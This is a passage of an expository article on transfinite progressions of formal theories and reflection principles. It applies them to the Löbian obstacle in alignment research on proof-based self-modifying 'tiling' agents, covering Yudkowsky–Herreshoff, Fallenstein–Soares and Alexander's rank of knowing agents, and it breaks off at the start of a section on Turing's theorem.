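# Transfinite progressions of theories as a model of trust between successive agents

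## Reflection principles, ordinals and agents that act on proofs

A transfinite progression of theories is a family of formal theories in which each member adds to the earlier ones a statement that they are reliable. The progression usually starts with Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, and continues along the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. Alan Turing invented the construction in his Princeton dissertation, published in 1939. Kurt Gödel had shown eight years earlier that no single consistent theory of this kind settles every question of arithmetic, and Turing wanted to know how far a systematic sequence of theories could overcome this limitation. Solomon Feferman greatly extended the work in 1962.

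Researchers in artificial intelligence have also taken up the construction. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft on "tiling" agents, programs that approve the construction of similar programs, which approve further ones in a repeating pattern. Their agents act only on proofs. Such an agent has to accept that whatever its successor proves is true, but Gödel's theorems prevent it from accepting this if the successor uses the same theory. If the agents instead use theories from a progression, with each agent's theory higher up than that of the agent it builds, each can vouch for the next. Whether this can support an indefinitely long line of successors depends partly on logic and partly on what the first agent's designers must take on trust.

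### An agent that acts only on proofs

The post that announced the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, defends the reliance on proofs by pointing to repeated risk. If each self-modification carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster through a thousand modifications would be about 37 per cent. Proofs have no such failure rate per step, because if the axioms are true, so is everything that follows from them, however long the chain of reasoning. The same post concedes that the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work, since first-order logic describes most real environments badly. It defends the model by analogy with chess, arguing that somebody who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power does not understand the game well enough to build a player with limited power. The analogy gives a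 reason to study the model but, as the post admits, no evidence that the model's difficulties carry over to real systems.

The model itself is simple. Let T be a theory that contains PA, and let G be a sentence expressing that the agent's goal comes about. The agent performs an action b only when it has found a proof in T of "if b, then G", or b → G for short. Now it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with a theory U. By reading the successor's source code, the agent can prove in T that the successor will do nothing without a proof. What it needs to prove is that whatever the successor does will bring about G. The inference goes like this:

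1. If the successor does b, then U proves b → G. (From the source code.)
2. If U proves b → G, then b → G.
3. Hence, if the successor does b, then G.

Line 2 is an instance of the soundness schema: *if U proves φ, then φ*. The agent needs this instance because its goal is not about proofs, and without it the agent has only a fact about which proofs exist.

The agent needs line 2 because it has to approve the successor before anybody knows which b the successor will choose. It could do without line 2 if it had the successor's proof and could check it, but the reason for building a successor is that it will meet situations and find proofs that the present agent has not.

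In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares work out the same inference for an agent concerned with expected utility. The agent has a fallback policy, which supplies a default action for every observation (doing nothing, say), and a clever but not fully trusted component called the suggester. After an observation, the suggester may propose an action, with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least that of the default. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this design does at least as well as the default.

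Suppose the agent wants to install a new version of itself, of the same design, with theory T′ and a default policy at least as good as the old one. It has to prove that the new version will do at least as well as the new default. Reading the code yields a disjunction. For every observation, either T′ proves that the chosen action is at least as good as the default, or the chosen action *is* the default. In the latter case there is nothing to show. In the former the agent needs the schema

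for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)

where φ(n) is the claim about utilities, with n coding the observation and the action. The "for every n" covers all observations at once. Fallenstein and Soares assume finite sets of observations and actions, so a finite list of separate instances would have served them too. A successor with no fixed bound on what it may meet needs the general form.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

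Gödel's 1931 work rules out the obvious choice, a successor that reasons exactly as its builder does (U = T).

The argument depends on coding formulas and proofs, which are finite strings of symbols, as numbers. Checking whether a number codes a proof of φ in T is a mechanical task, so "T proves φ" can be expressed as a sentence of arithmetic, Prov_T(φ), meaning that some number codes such a proof. The consistency statement Con(T) is the sentence "T does not prove 0 = 1". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, contains PA and has axioms that a computer program can list, then T does not prove Con(T). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, this is a result about provability in T itself. A different theory may well prove Con(T), and progressions rely on this possibility.

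When U is T and φ is 0 = 1, the soundness schema gives "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". PA proves that 0 and 1 differ. So if T proves this instance, T also proves that it does not prove 0 = 1. That statement is Con(T), so by Gödel's theorem T is inconsistent. Hence no consistent theory of this kind proves its own soundness. Fallenstein and Soares observe that standard techniques of self-reference can produce a theory that contains the schema for itself. Such a theory is useless to an agent because it is inconsistent and so proves that every action reaches the goal.

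Löb's theorem extends the trouble beyond the instance 0 = 1 to the sentences about actions and goals that the agent cares about, so the agent cannot make do with soundness for those sentences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the theorem to a puzzle that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had used a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. In 1955 Martin Löb published a proof that it is, along with a general theorem: *if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ*.

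The proof takes a few lines once Gödel's theorem is available.

1. Suppose T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ. Let S be the theory T + ¬φ.
2. S proves ¬φ, so by the supposition S proves ¬Prov_T(φ): T does not prove φ.
3. If S were inconsistent, T would refute ¬φ and so prove φ. T itself can prove this conditional, and so can S.
4. From lines 2 and 3, S proves that S is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, S is inconsistent. So T proves φ.

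In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) remark that Löb's theorem for a sentence φ is in effect Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for the theory with ¬φ added, and the proof confirms this. Conversely, substituting 0 = 1 for φ in Löb's theorem gives Gödel's theorem.

As a result, the agent can prove "if my theory proves that b reaches the goal, then b reaches the goal" only for actions b that it has already proved to reach the goal, and it doesn't need the schema for those. Fallenstein and Soares show what the full schema would do in their version. If T proved its own soundness for every claim of the form "this action is at least as good as the default", it would prove all those claims, and so prove that no possible policy is worse than the default. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

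So the successor's theory U must differ from T, and T must prove that U is sound. The simplest way to arrange this is to define T as U plus new axioms stating that U is sound.

### Consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

A theory is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. No single sentence of arithmetic expresses this, because no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth, as Alfred Tarski showed. Logicians therefore work with reflection principles, most of which are schemas with one axiom for each formula. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*, sets out the usual ones side by side:

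- Consistency, Con(T): T does not prove 0 = 1.
- Local reflection, Rfn(T): for each sentence φ, the axiom Prov_T(φ) → φ.
- Uniform reflection, RFN(T): for each formula φ(x), the axiom ∀x (Prov_T(φ(ẋ)) → φ(x)).

The dotted ẋ allows quantification into a proof predicate by writing the numeral for x into the sentence for each number x. A single axiom of uniform reflection thus covers φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and all the rest. Uniform reflection includes local reflection (the case where x does not occur in φ), and local reflection includes consistency (the case of 0 = 1). We will say that T trusts U if T proves every instance of uniform reflection for U, RFN(U).

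The value of a reflection principle depends on the kind of sentence it is applied to, and logicians classify sentences by their quantifiers. The simplest are the Δ0 formulas, in which every quantifier has an upper bound, so a finite search settles each case. One unbounded "there exists" in front of a Δ0 formula makes a Σ1 formula, and one unbounded "for all" makes a Π1 formula. A Π2 sentence has the form "for all x there exists a y such that…", a Σ2 sentence has the form "there exists an x such that for all y…", and each further alternation of quantifiers raises the index by one. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1. So is Con(T), since it means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. "This program halts" is Σ1, and "this program halts on every input" is Π2. An agent's goals fall into the same classes. If the environment is computable,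 "the AI never destroys the world" is Π1, while "the button gets pressed at some time" is Σ1.

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because it can verify a number that witnesses the sentence. If a theory T contains PA, Con(T) therefore guarantees that every Π1 theorem of T is true. If one were false, it would have a counterexample, PA would verify the counterexample, and T would be inconsistent.

A consistent theory can still prove false sentences. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, yet it proves the false Σ1 sentence that PA proves 0 = 1. An agent that reasoned in this theory and searched for a contradiction in PA would have a proof from the start that its search will succeed. Logicians call a theory n-consistent if it proves no false Σn sentence, so PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but not 1-consistent.

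Everything that local reflection adds to a theory T already follows from T together with the true Π1 sentences, even though local reflection covers sentences of every class and so looks far stronger than consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a short argument for this. For any axiom Prov_T(φ) → φ, if T proves φ, then T also proves the axiom. If T does not prove φ, then ¬Prov_T(φ) is a true Π1 sentence, and the axiom follows from it by logic alone. Iterating local reflection does not get past this limit. Frittaion credits Feferman with the exact result for PA: the sentences provable by iterating local reflection, however far, are those that follow from PA and the true Π1 sentences, and iterating consistency alone gives the same ones.

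The argument fails for uniform reflection because a single axiom of RFN(T) covers infinitely many sentences. The sentence φ(ẋ) may be provable for some x and not for others, and no single case distinction handles every x. Showing that this matters requires an example, and the best-known one uses ordinals.

### Ordinals up to ε0, and an example

The ordinals begin with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first ordinal after all of these is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and, after infinitely many more, ω·2. Later ordinals include ω·3, ω², ω³, ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond every finite tower of ω's is ε0, which is also the least ordinal α for which ω^α = α. Every ordinal except 0 is either a successor, which comes directly after another ordinal, or a limit, like ω or ε0, which is the first ordinal after an increasing sequence with no last member.

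The ordinals are well-founded, meaning they contain no infinite descending sequence. A descent from ω can be arbitrarily long, but it must end, because its first step is to some finite number, such as a million, and from there it can take at most a million more steps. Well-foundedness justifies transfinite induction, the rule that if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, it holds of every ordinal.

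Each ordinal below ε0 has a finite expression built from ω, addition and powers, so numbers can code these expressions and a program can compare them. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that PA proves transfinite induction up to each particular ordinal below ε0, and that induction up to ε0 suffices to prove PA consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA therefore does not prove induction up to ε0. *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh, 2021) notes that nearly everybody accepts every principle in Gentzen's proof as finitary except the well-foundedness of ε0.

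The example goes back to Reuben Goodstein in 1944. The sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents, and their exponents in turn, also written in base 2. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The next step writes the result in base 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it goes to 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, 60, 83 and 109, and keeps growing for a very long time. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps this takes has more than 120 million digits.

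Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and ordinals show why. Put ω in place of the current base. The sequence from 4 then begins

ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2, …

Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller, so the ordinals decrease at every step even while the numbers grow. No sequence of ordinals below ε0 can decrease forever, so the sequence of numbers ends.

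Let Good(n) be the sentence "the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0". For each particular n, PA proves Good(n), for instance by running the sequence to its end. But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove "for all n, Good(n)". Uniform reflection closes the gap in one step. For each n the ordinals involved stay below some finite tower of ω's, whose height a program can compute from n, and PA proves induction up to that tower. The recipe for writing out these proofs is regular enough for PA to verify that it always works. PA therefore proves

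for every n, PA proves Good(n)

and the instance of RFN(PA) for Good turns this into "for every n, Good(n)".

Local reflection cannot prove the general statement that Good(n) holds for every n. It yields only the individual instances Good(0), Good(1) and so on, which PA already proves. Using it to reach the general statement would require knowing that PA proves that statement, and PA does not. Adding true Π1 sentences to PA as axioms does not help either. The length of a Goodstein sequence, as a function of its starting point, outgrows every function that PA proves to be defined everywhere, and the added axioms do not produce faster-growing ones. By the ceiling on local reflection, no amount of iteration will prove the general statement, which uniform reflection proves in a single application. An agent that uses local reflection can therefore clear a successor for only one job at a time,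 while uniform reflection lets it clear the successor for all jobs of a certain kind.

### Computable ordinals and Kleene's O

If PA + RFN(PA) trusts PA, then adding the reflection principle for PA + RFN(PA) gives a theory that trusts PA + RFN(PA), and so on. Continuing past the finite stages requires ordinals as indices, but the variables of PA range over natural numbers, so an ordinal can enter the theory only through a number or program that represents it.

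An ordinal is computable if some program can decide, for any two natural numbers, which comes first in an ordering whose length is that ordinal. For example, putting all even numbers before all odd ones gives an ordering of length ω·2. There are only countably many programs, so the computable ordinals stop at some countable ordinal. Logicians call this first non-computable ordinal the Church–Kleene ordinal. It is far larger than ε0.

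The standard way of naming all the computable ordinals is a set of natural numbers that Stephen Kleene defined in 1938, known as Kleene's O. A member of O is a notation for an ordinal. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* gives, there are three ways of forming notations:

- The number 0 is a notation for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a notation for α, then 2^a is a notation for α + 1.
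- If the program e halts on every input, and its outputs e(0), e(1), e(2), … are notations each of which lies below the next, then 3·5^e is a notation for the limit of their ordinals.

One notation lies below another if it is used in building the other. Each finite ordinal has exactly one notation, and those for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 16. Every infinite computable ordinal has infinitely many notations. For example, a program that lists 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, … gives one notation for ω. A program that lists only every second one of these gives another, and so does any differently written program with the same outputs.

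No formula of arithmetic defines O, so no program can decide whether a number belongs to it. For 3·5^e to belong to O, the program e must halt on every input, which is already a Π2 condition, and all its outputs must belong to O too.

### The definition of a progression

With notations in hand, a progression based on uniform reflection assigns a theory T(a) to each notation a. PA serves as the starting theory, and the clauses follow the three ways of forming notations:

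- At zero, T(0) = PA.
- At a successor, T(2^a) = T(a) + RFN(T(a)).
- At a limit, T(3·5^e) is the union of T(e(0)), T(e(1)), T(e(2)) and so on.

Replacing RFN with Con or Rfn gives the consistency progression or the local reflection progression, respectively. The definition looks circular because the axioms of each stage mention provability at earlier stages. Standard results on self-reference resolve this by supplying a single mechanical procedure that turns any number a into a Σ1 formula defining the axioms of T(a), such that PA proves the clauses above.

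Whenever a < b, T(b) proves the soundness schema for T(a). An agent that reasons in T(b) can therefore trust a successor that reasons in T(a), inferring a statement from the fact that the successor has proved it. Each handover moves to a smaller ordinal, so a chain of handovers must be finite, though its length need not be fixed at the start.

Indexing the theories by the ordinals themselves would be simpler, but it works only up to ω. T(ω), as a set of axioms, is the union of the finite stages, whichever notation for ω is used. The stage ω + 1, however, has to contain uniform reflection for T(ω). That principle includes the formula "T(ω) proves x", and writing this formula requires a definite description of the axioms of T(ω), in effect a program that lists them. Many different programs list the same axioms. Walsh points out that the naive definition, even for plain consistency, does not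 determine the theory at ω + 1.

The choice of program can make a difference even though all the programs list the same axioms. Let e be the program that lists the notations 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on. Let e′ do the same, except that before each output it looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture among the numbers up to that point, and changes its behaviour if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, e and e′ have the same outputs, and the two versions of T(ω) have the same axioms. But proving this may require proving Goldbach's conjecture. A theory that cannot prove the conjecture may therefore be unable to prove that the two descriptions define the same theory, and reflection on one need not yield reflection on the other. Pakhomov and colleagues call the construction intensional because what a stage proves depends on how the ordinal is presented as well as on which ordinal it is.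 Turing already knew this, and *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) traces the problem of finding "natural" notations back to him. Turing, and later Feferman, deliberately used the freedom to choose a presentation in their completeness theorems.

T(a) is sound for every notation a in O. The proof is by transfinite induction, since PA is sound and soundness is preserved both by adding RFN and by taking unions. But if a only looks like a notation, T(a) can be inconsistent. Self-reference allows a program e whose first output e(0) is 2^(3·5^e), which would be the successor of the limit that e is supposed to define. The axioms of T(3·5^e) then include those of T(e(0)), and T(e(0)) proves that T(3·5^e) is consistent. So T(3·5^e) proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. An agent given this theory could justify any action. Whoever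 assigns a stage of the progression to an agent therefore has to know that the stage's index belongs to O, and there is no mechanical test for that.

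## The view that trust runs out after finitely many successors

Suppose the designers have chosen an index for the first agent that belongs to Kleene's O. In a downward chain, each agent reasons in a weaker theory than its builder's, from lower in the progression, and the builder can prove its successor's theory sound. Downward chains along the ordinals always end. In an upward chain, each agent reasons in a stronger theory than its builder's, as one would want from a machine that improves itself, but such chains are impossible.

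### Why a trusted successor is always weaker

Let T be the parent's theory and U the successor's. Suppose that U has all the axioms of T and some more, and that T trusts U. The parent can confirm from the description of U that nothing is missing. For any sentence φ, it can then reason in T as follows:

1. If T proves φ, then U proves φ. (U has all of T's axioms.)
2. If U proves φ, then φ. (T trusts U.)
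3. Hence, if T proves φ, then φ.

So T trusts itself. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for a sentence φ only if it proves φ. Since the argument works for every φ, T proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

Line 1 assumes that T can prove that U contains T. Describing U so obscurely that T cannot prove this does not avoid the contradiction. If U contains T, then U proves whatever T proves, including that U is sound. So U proves its own soundness and is inconsistent. T can prove that U proves a contradiction and, because T also proves that U is sound, T proves the contradiction too. Weakening soundness to consistency does not help. If T proves only that U is consistent, U proves this too, so U is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

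A successor whose theory is simply different, neither stronger nor weaker, fares no better. Suppose T trusts U and U proves φ. Then T can check the proof, infer φ from its trust in U, and so prove φ itself. Hence T proves everything that U proves. It also proves Con(U), which U cannot. Any successor that a parent trusts about the whole of arithmetic therefore has strictly fewer theorems than the parent. (Parents that trust their successors only about some classes of sentence have more freedom.)

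### The hierarchy of agents

Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest downward chain, in which T0 is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and each later theory adds the soundness schema for the one before. All these theories are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite number so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. An agent that reasons in T7 can build a successor that reasons in T6, which can build one that reasons in T5, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in ZFC and cannot justify an eighth in the same way. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this particularly satisfactory.

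Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's hierarchy continues the indices into the transfinite. We consider only ordinals below ε0, each with its standard expression, to avoid complications from the choice of notation. Let T(α) be the theory at α, starting again from PA. An agent at α can build one at β exactly when β is below α. Each theory trusts all those below it, but if β is at least α, T(β) contains T(α), and the argument just given rules out trust. Every chain of agents is therefore a descending sequence of ordinals, which must end.

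At the limit stage ω, an agent can build a successor at any finite stage, but T(ω) does not prove the general statement that T(n) is sound for every n. T(ω) is the union of the finite stages, and a proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every proof in T(ω) is a proof in some T(n). T(ω) can prove this, so if it also proved the general statement, it would prove its own soundness. The agent at ω must therefore choose a particular n before it approves a successor, and it cannot approve a design that will pick its own n later. An agent at ω + 1 can approve such a design, because an agent at ω is itself a design of this kind.

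Now take a first agent at ω·2 + 3 and let the chain descend as slowly as it can.

| Handovers | Number |
|---|---|
| From ω·2 + 3 through ω·2 + 2 and ω·2 + 1 to ω·2 | 3 |
| From ω·2 to ω + m, where the agent at ω·2 chooses m | 1 |
| From ω + m down to ω, one stage at a time | m |
| From ω to n, where the agent at ω chooses n | 1 |
| From n down to 0, one stage at a time | n |

The chain has m + n + 5 handovers in total, which is 1,001,005 when m = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000. Nobody has to know m when the first agent starts work, or n until m + 4 handovers have taken place. The agents can base both choices on what they have learned in the meantime, and neither number has an upper limit. For example, the agent at ω could set n to the length of the Goodstein sequence from 4.

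Agents that start from an ordinal above ω can wait longer before setting a maximum number of later handovers. From ω, the first handover sets this maximum, while from ω·2 it sets only how long the agents may wait before they have to choose one. An agent at ω² first moves to some ω·k + m, and so chooses how many more times its descendants can make this kind of choice.

### Arbitrarily long chains and infinite ones

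For every number N, some chain from ω has more than N handovers. It is easy to confuse this with the false claim that some chain from ω has more than N handovers for every N, which differs only in the order of "every" and "some". Such a chain would be infinite, and every chain from ω is finite.

The possible chains from ω form a tree. The agent at ω is the root, with one branch for each n that it might choose. Every path through the tree ends, yet there is no longest path. This is possible only because the root has infinitely many branches. By Kőnig's lemma, a tree that branches finitely at every point and has no infinite path is finite, and so has a longest path. If the agent and all its descendants could each choose among only finitely many successors, the chain's length would therefore have a fixed maximum that someone could in principle work out before the chain started.

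A machine with a fixed amount of memory has room for some number k of binary digits of index, so there are at most 2^k indices. A descending chain uses each index at most once, so it has at most 2^k − 1 handovers. A plain counter that starts at 2^k − 1 already allows that many, so transfinite indices cannot make the chain longer. They help only if later agents may acquire more memory than the first one had, because then an agent at a limit stage can choose a number that its ancestors could not have stored.

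### Whether a long finite chain is enough

The discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* mentions a billion successive self-modifications. An agent at stage one billion can start a chain of that length, so even that many handovers don't require an infinite ordinal.

The number of handovers is larger if continuing to run counts as building a successor. It does in Fallenstein and Soares's model, where an action also determines the agent's next state, so deciding to leave the code unchanged is a choice of successor. Even so, an agent that made a billion decisions a second for a billion years would make about 3 × 10²⁵ handovers, which an 85-bit counter can hold.

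The true number of successors may also be very small. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an Arbital post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, argues that talk of billions of changes is misleading and that the most extreme realistic case is more like tens. Once AI systems do most of the work of designing AI, ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold, and by then the earlier design work is obsolete. Developers can also save up small changes and deploy them together, which Christiano estimates would reduce speed by less than a quarter. These rough estimates concern major redesigns rather than every moment at which an agent keeps running. But the reply doesn't depend on them, because a finite chain can be long enough on either way of counting.

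So the bare number of handovers is a weak objection to finite chains. A better one concerns what happens at the bottom. The agent at stage 0 can still act on proofs that it finds itself, but it cannot use the general argument to approve another agent like itself. It will turn down a rewrite that is no riskier than the ones its ancestors approved, and its only reason for doing so is that the counter has reached zero. If a harmless default action is available, this may be a tolerable way to stop. If the goal requires the agents to go on adapting with no end date, it is a failure, and the designers will have built it in from the start. (The floor could be lower. PA proves the soundness of each of its finitely axiomatised parts, so an agent at stage 0 could hand over to one that reasons in such a part. This only makes the successors weaker still.)

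Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. An agent at stage 1 can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so it could approve a program that must run such a sequence to its end from any number a user enters. Its successor at stage 0 can prove that the program works for any particular number, but not that it works for all numbers. Ordinals measure this loss. PA proves transfinite induction only up to each ordinal below ε0, while the theory at stage 1 proves it up to each ordinal below ε1, the next solution after ε0 of the equation ω^α = α. At stage 2 the bound is the solution after that. Each handover from one finite stage to the stage below lowers the bound to the previous solution.

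A parent can partly make up for this loss of strength by passing on what it has already proved. If the parent has proved a sentence θ and trusts U, it also trusts U with θ added as an axiom, because a proof of φ from U and θ amounts to a proof in U of "if θ, then φ". The parent trusts U about that conditional and has proved θ, so it can conclude φ. The successor at stage 0 could therefore start with the theorem about Goodstein sequences as an axiom. But it cannot inherit the reflection schema behind the theorem, which would let it prove further results of this kind that its parent never thought of. Even with such additions, the parent trusts the successor's theory, so that theory is strictly weaker than the parent's.

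How much this loss matters depends on the agent's work. Engineers use little mathematics that goes beyond PA, so an agent could lose a great many levels of reflection without any effect on its bridge designs. The loss would affect its ability to approve other agents that act on proofs, which is the task that needs reflection. A long finite chain is therefore good enough for designers who can set a generous limit in advance and accept that every successor can prove less arithmetic in principle than its builder. A longer chain does not help designers who want successors to become better reasoners in the logical sense.

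Christiano would drop the requirement of proof. He holds that people have no axiom of self-trust, and that they trust themselves, so far as they do, because they have observed themselves to be reliable. An agent could likewise treat its successor's conclusions as strong evidence, which later findings might overturn. This may well be the right way to build a real system, but it replaces the agent in the model with another kind of agent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch first results for agents that maximise expected utility.

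### Alexander's measure of what an agent knows

The argument so far has assumed that all the agents take their theories from one progression. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, gives another argument for finite chains that does not need this assumption. He considers agents that do nothing but list facts, alone and with unlimited time. He identifies an agent with the set of sentences that it knows. Everything it knows is true, its knowledge is closed under logical deduction, and some program can list all of it.

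Alexander ranks these agents by ordinals, and he uses computer programs as notations. The set of notations is the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs to it whenever all the outputs of the program belong to it. Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all its outputs. Some examples show how this works:

- A program that stops at once without printing anything has no outputs that could fail the test, so it is a notation, and it stands for 0.
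- A program that prints this first program and then stops stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2.
- A program that runs for ever and prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for ω.
- A program that prints only the program for ω stands for ω + 1.

The system is a simplified version of Kleene's O, with one clause instead of three. No program lists all the notations and nothing else. If one did, all its outputs would be notations, so it would be a notation itself and would appear in its own list. Its ordinal would then be greater than itself, which is impossible.

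The rank of an agent is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation. An agent that knows only the notations for 0, 1 and 2 has rank 3. If an agent knows that a program is a notation, the ordinal it stands for counts towards the agent's rank, even if the agent hasn't worked out which ordinal that is.

Alexander's main theorem concerns agents that know at least the basic rule about notations, namely that a program all of whose outputs are notations is a notation. Suppose that agent A knows that agent B is truthful, and also knows B's code. Then A has a higher rank than B. The proof goes like this:

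1. From B's code, A can write a program p that lists exactly the programs that B knows to be notations.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that all the outputs of p are notations.
3. By the basic rule, A knows that p is a notation.
4. The ordinal of p is the smallest one greater than every ordinal for which B knows a notation, and this is B's rank.
5. A's rank is greater than any ordinal for which A knows a notation, so it is greater than B's rank.

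Alexander says that A "totally endorses" B when A has both kinds of knowledge. The formal definition requires slightly less than B's complete code. For each formula, A need only know a program that lists the cases in which B knows the formula holds. Since no sequence of ordinals descends forever, there is no infinite sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next. An agent also cannot totally endorse itself, because its rank would have to be greater than itself. William Reinhardt had already proved this in the 1980s by other means.

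In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) applies the theorem to machines that build machines. He assumes that a parent that creates a child without help knows the child's code. If the parent also knows that the child is truthful, the child ranks lower than the parent. The same holds when an agent rewrites itself, with the old version as the parent and the new version as the child. It also holds if the parent picks the child at random from several designs. To know that the chosen child is truthful, the parent must know that every design is truthful, so it outranks them all. Alexander compares this limit to the Knight–Darwin law, a principle from nineteenth-century biology that no line of organisms can continue for ever with a single parent in each generation. He concludes that an infinite line of truthful machines whose creators know them to be truthful must include some machines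 with more than one creator.

The theorem covers agents of very different designs, since it does not refer to a progression. But it assumes more than the hierarchy of agents does. A trusts B's claims about which programs are notations, and these claims go beyond arithmetic because arithmetic cannot define the set of notations. Alexander acknowledges that logicians have constructed infinite descending chains of theories, but replies that those constructions work only in languages too weak to express such claims. His result therefore leaves open what happens when agents trust one another only about arithmetic.

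### Copies, costly simulation and the meaning of the rank

Alexander points out that an agent can print a copy of itself if it knows its own code, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful, since it would then know the same of itself. This is correct. The theorem prevents a machine from knowing both the code and the truthfulness of an equal or superior machine it has built, but it does not prevent the machine from building one. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot go ahead without this knowledge, but an engineer who tests a product and then ships it can.

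For this reason, Alexander goes too far in his 2019 paper when he suggests that the theorem rules out, or at least severely limits, an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. He reasons that a designer who wants a highly intelligent child should make sure that it believes no mathematical falsehoods, and then assumes that the designer *knows* it believes none. That is a large step, because a designer can succeed in making a child truthful without ever being able to prove that it is.

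The objection that a child may think too fast for its parent to simulate is easier to answer, because the proof doesn't require the parent to run the child's code. The parent can write a general program that takes any agent's code and simulates the agent as it lists notations, then paste the child's code into that program as text. It can reason about the resulting program without executing it. Rank also has little to do with performance. Alexander accepts that a child may work faster than its parent and solve practical problems better, even though its rank is lower.

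Alexander defends the rank as a measure of intelligence by comparison with a ladder. Anyone who has found a notation by some technique can repeat the technique, so getting essentially further takes a new idea, which calls for creativity and a gift for generalisation. No agent can climb the whole ladder, since no program lists all the notations. This defence makes it plausible that the rank reflects one kind of mathematical ability, but it doesn't show that an agent of higher rank is more capable overall. Alexander grants that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name, and notes that an agent of higher rank need not know everything that one of lower rank knows. These limitations don't affect the conclusion about chains, which is stated without reference to the rank. Even if the rank is worthless as a test of intelligence, no infinite sequence of such agents exists in which each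 totally endorses the next.

New information is a more serious difficulty. A child may learn things that its parent never knew, including mathematics. For example, a teacher it trusts might tell it that some program is a notation. Alexander replies that a machine has made only finitely many observations at any given time, so one could tell the parent what they were before comparing the two. But this raises the parent's rank as well. The comparison is then between the child and a better-informed version of its parent, while the parent that actually built the child may rank below the child after it has learned. If every generation learns something new in this way, the ranks need not fall. The theorem is best read as a limit on lines of agents that receive no mathematical help from outside, and the 2020 paper states its conclusion in much the same way.

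### Creators who hide code from each other

Alexander allows one exception within a population of machines. Suppose that X and X′ build Y together, each writing part of the code and keeping it secret from the other. If X and X′ trust each other, both can trust Y, even though neither knows Y's full code. The theorem then applies to neither of them, and Y may outrank both. Alexander suggests that machines might need to collaborate if their kind is to continue, and that people who want a robust population should therefore build many different ones. For anyone more worried about losing control, he draws the opposite lesson, that if humanity built only one such machine, the theorem would limit how far it could reproduce.

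The exception is limited. If one agent alone created both X and X′ and can work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, then Y ranks below that agent. Two collaborators with the same parent may gain a generation or two by keeping secrets, but they cannot start a line of successors that eventually outranks that parent.

The secrecy only prevents X from learning a fact that would raise X's own rank; it does not make Y more able. If X saw the rest of the code while still knowing that Y is truthful, X would outrank Y at once. The arrangement also gives an agent that acts on proofs no new source of trust. X has to believe that the hidden half of Y is sound, but it cannot prove this from code it has not seen. It must rely on a premise about X′, and somebody has to supply that premise before the two agents begin.

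## The view that climbing reaches every arithmetical truth

Each handover in a chain of trust leads to a weaker theory, so the strength of the first agent's theory matters a great deal. The designers can place that agent at any stage of the progression for which they have a notation. The argument for starting higher is that each true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage above PA. Turing showed this for Π1 sentences, and Feferman showed it for all the others.

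### Turing's theorem

Turing proved in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves the sentence. The consistency progression, which adds only the consistency statement Con at each successor step, is enough for this. Let C(a) be its stage at a.

The central trick needs no ordinals. Take Goldbach's conjecture, and describe the axioms of PA in an unusual way. Call the theory described PA*:

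- Every axiom of PA is an axiom of PA*.
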